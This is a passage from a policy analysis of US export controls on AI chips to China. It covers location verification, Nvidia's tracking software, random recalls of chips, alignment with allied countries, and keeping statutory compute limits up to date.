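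The location check can rule out China without identifying the building that houses a chip. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A round trip through fibre over that distance takes about a third of a millisecond. The check could not tell Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor across the strait. It would also need good accuracy in some places to rule out China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the round trip took less than 1.4 milliseconds.

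A smuggler who delays the chip's reply makes the chip seem farther away, which raises suspicion. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private high-speed cables could make a distant chip seem near. This works if the checker estimates distance from normal internet speeds, but not if the checker uses the physical limit on signal speed. Taking over a landmark or copying the chip's secret key to a machine in the permitted country would be more effective.

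Chips also cannot respond while boxed, so the method misses diversion on the way to the data centre. BIS would need a register of which chips should be online, and would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to investigate.

Tracking chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is about $2 for each chip Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026. Yet the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, Newsroom America reported. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But engineers had already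 built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia has since developed its own tool.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from data about the servers and from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It monitors more than 100,000 chips, compared with the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and could drop it when the political pressure eases. Its chief executive told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026).

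**Fears of hidden controls.** Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shut-off in the H20. Nvidia opposed American proposals for a shut-off, arguing that any secret way into a chip would also help hackers, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check does not need secret access, since the chip only has to respond to a query. Nvidia has also published Fleet Intelligence as open-source software, so customers can inspect what it does. Buyers may still worry that a chip that can report its location could later be shut off remotely. That fear helps Huawei and gives Nvidia a commercial reason to keep tracking voluntary.

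A true shut-off would protect better against political reversal, because a later government could withdraw permission from chips already delivered. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 tiny blocks on each chip, any of which could halt the chip if the block did not receive a valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. But Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work had begun in April 2026, they would not be in wide use until between late 2031 and 2034.

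**Recalling chips at random.** A simpler check is to demand particular chips back. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. If a share m of a company's chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them, the chance of asking for at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

About 37 per cent of the processors Megaspeed had imported were missing from Nvidia's count. If those chips were gone, ten requests for randomly chosen chips would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Megaspeed could have produced the chips if they were only in storage. Data centres already replace failed chips, so a few requests would add little work, though the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Owners would complain of the disruption, and a host government could forbid shipping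 chips to the embassies.

On-site inspections are more effective when they are unannounced. The version of the Chip Security Act quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspectors who come on a known date give smugglers time to prepare. Commerce could also choose the weakest option on the list and still comply with the law, so companies that fail to defeat the bill may focus on influencing that choice.

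GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, also supported the bill in a letter to congressional leaders and acknowledged that they would benefit from it, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Patashnik's research suggests that such companies would help the law survive, though they might also press for expensive equipment where a random recall would be enough.

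### Keeping allies from undercutting the rules

American controls on chipmaking equipment are only as strong as those of the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls before Washington restricted sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to require American permission instead. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Beijing has denounced the defence bill's chip measures as a threat to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

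A deadline can get allies to adopt controls quickly, but it gives them no stake in whether the controls work. They may adopt the rules and enforce them weakly, as members of CoCom did, or cite American permission for one sale to justify sales of their own.

Controls that several countries set jointly would take longer to agree on but might be harder to weaken. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had agreed to change their controls on China only by consensus, a president who wanted to sell H200s would have had to persuade four other governments. Those governments could also have delayed the remote access rule of November 2026. The White House would be the most likely to oppose such an arrangement, since it prefers separate deals, and any member could leave. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India also suggests that a consensus rule restrains small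 members more than powerful ones.

Belfield proposes exchanging chips for safeguards, which would give countries outside the group a reason to cooperate. The AI Diffusion Rule did this in a limited way. Each special deal with a single government weakens such an offer, and large exports of Chinese chips would weaken it too.

### Giving companies less reason to fight

Giving domestic buyers priority sets some large companies against others. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, supported the GAIN AI Act. The policy also costs the government almost nothing, and Nvidia now says it supports "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries. But the policy restricts exports only during a shortage. Once American buyers have all the chips they want, they have no reason to object to sales to China, and the rule stops limiting those sales even if it remains law.

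Compensation would directly reduce chipmakers' losses. Nvidia's profit in the October quarter of fiscal 2026 was about 56 per cent of its revenue. At that margin, the $10 billion in annual revenue that Bloomberg Intelligence thought Nvidia might get from H200s in China would yield $5.6 billion in profit, more than twelve times the budget requested for BIS. The true loss would be smaller, because Nvidia can sell much of its limited output elsewhere. Taxpayers would reasonably object to paying one of the world's most profitable companies for obeying the law, and Congress could stop the payments in any budget.

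Mast's bill offered compensation in another form, by speeding up exports to allies for trusted American companies. This costs the Treasury nothing and gives chipmakers a benefit they would lose if the law were repealed. But it also reduces scrutiny of shipments to countries from which smugglers might divert chips.

Companies' public positions are a poor guide to how long they will accept a control. At the December hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had lobbied against Banks's bill the year before, and asked why the company now said it supported the bill. Two months before the hearing, Nvidia had been trying to weaken it. The company changed its position while it was under investigation, and may change it again.

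### Keeping limits up to date

A fixed limit becomes stricter or looser as technology changes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities. Ansari notes that computing power for leading models has doubled about every six months, and that the act allows changes to this threshold but contains no formula for making them.

A formula would have to reflect the control's purpose. A limit meant to keep China a set distance behind the best American chips should rise as those chips improve, while one meant to keep China below a fixed level of dangerous capability should fall as better methods make each chip more useful. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the remote access rule's limit of 757 H100s would have to fall to about 252 after one year and 84 after two to prevent the same training run.

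According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 6875 (119th) Bill Overview*, Mast's original bill would have let the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of officials from several departments, update the bill's technical limits. That avoids waiting for Congress, but officials who can lower a limit can usually also raise it. Congress could let them lower a limit at any time but require a congressional vote to raise it. Requiring only a written explanation would be weaker, because Congress tried that for supercomputers and the limit kept rising.

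Regular reviews take up officials' time, leave exporters less certain about the rules, and give lobbyists a date to prepare for. It matters a great deal whether the old limit stays in force when a review is late. If it does, companies that want a change have to press for a decision, but if it lapses, as the 18-month Blackwell ban would, they can get what they want through delay alone.

### Which of these would have changed 2025

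| Event | Most useful device | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to the AI Diffusion Rule, May | A statutory version of the rule | Repeal would have needed Congress, though officials could still have neglected enforcement |
| Promise of H20 licences, July | Congressional review | A delay and a public argument, but probably no block |
| Approval of the H200, December | Limits in statute | No sale unless Congress first changed the law |
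| Smuggling | Random recalls, auditors and informants | Earlier discovery, if BIS acted on the findings |
| Renting chips abroad | A legal duty to restrict remote access | Restrictions before 2026 |

Statutory limits are probably the only measure that would have stopped the H200 decision. Blocking it through congressional review would have required a two-thirds vote against a position popular in the president's own party, days after lawmakers had dropped the milder GAIN AI Act. Better enforcement would have reduced smuggling but left the president free to approve legal sales. Giving American buyers priority would not have stopped those sales either, since Nvidia reportedly had a large stock of finished H200s.

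Writing the October 2023 limits into law would not have preserved the H20 control, because the chip was legal under those limits. Congress would have had to set a lower performance limit, or a limit on memory bandwidth, before most officials thought the H20 was a problem.

Timing is the larger difficulty. Congress could most easily have written the limits into law in 2023 or 2024, when the president supported them. But a statute seemed less urgent then because BIS could tighten the rules by itself. By the time supporters of the controls needed a statute, the president opposed it, and they had to wait for a scandal before the defence bill offered another chance.
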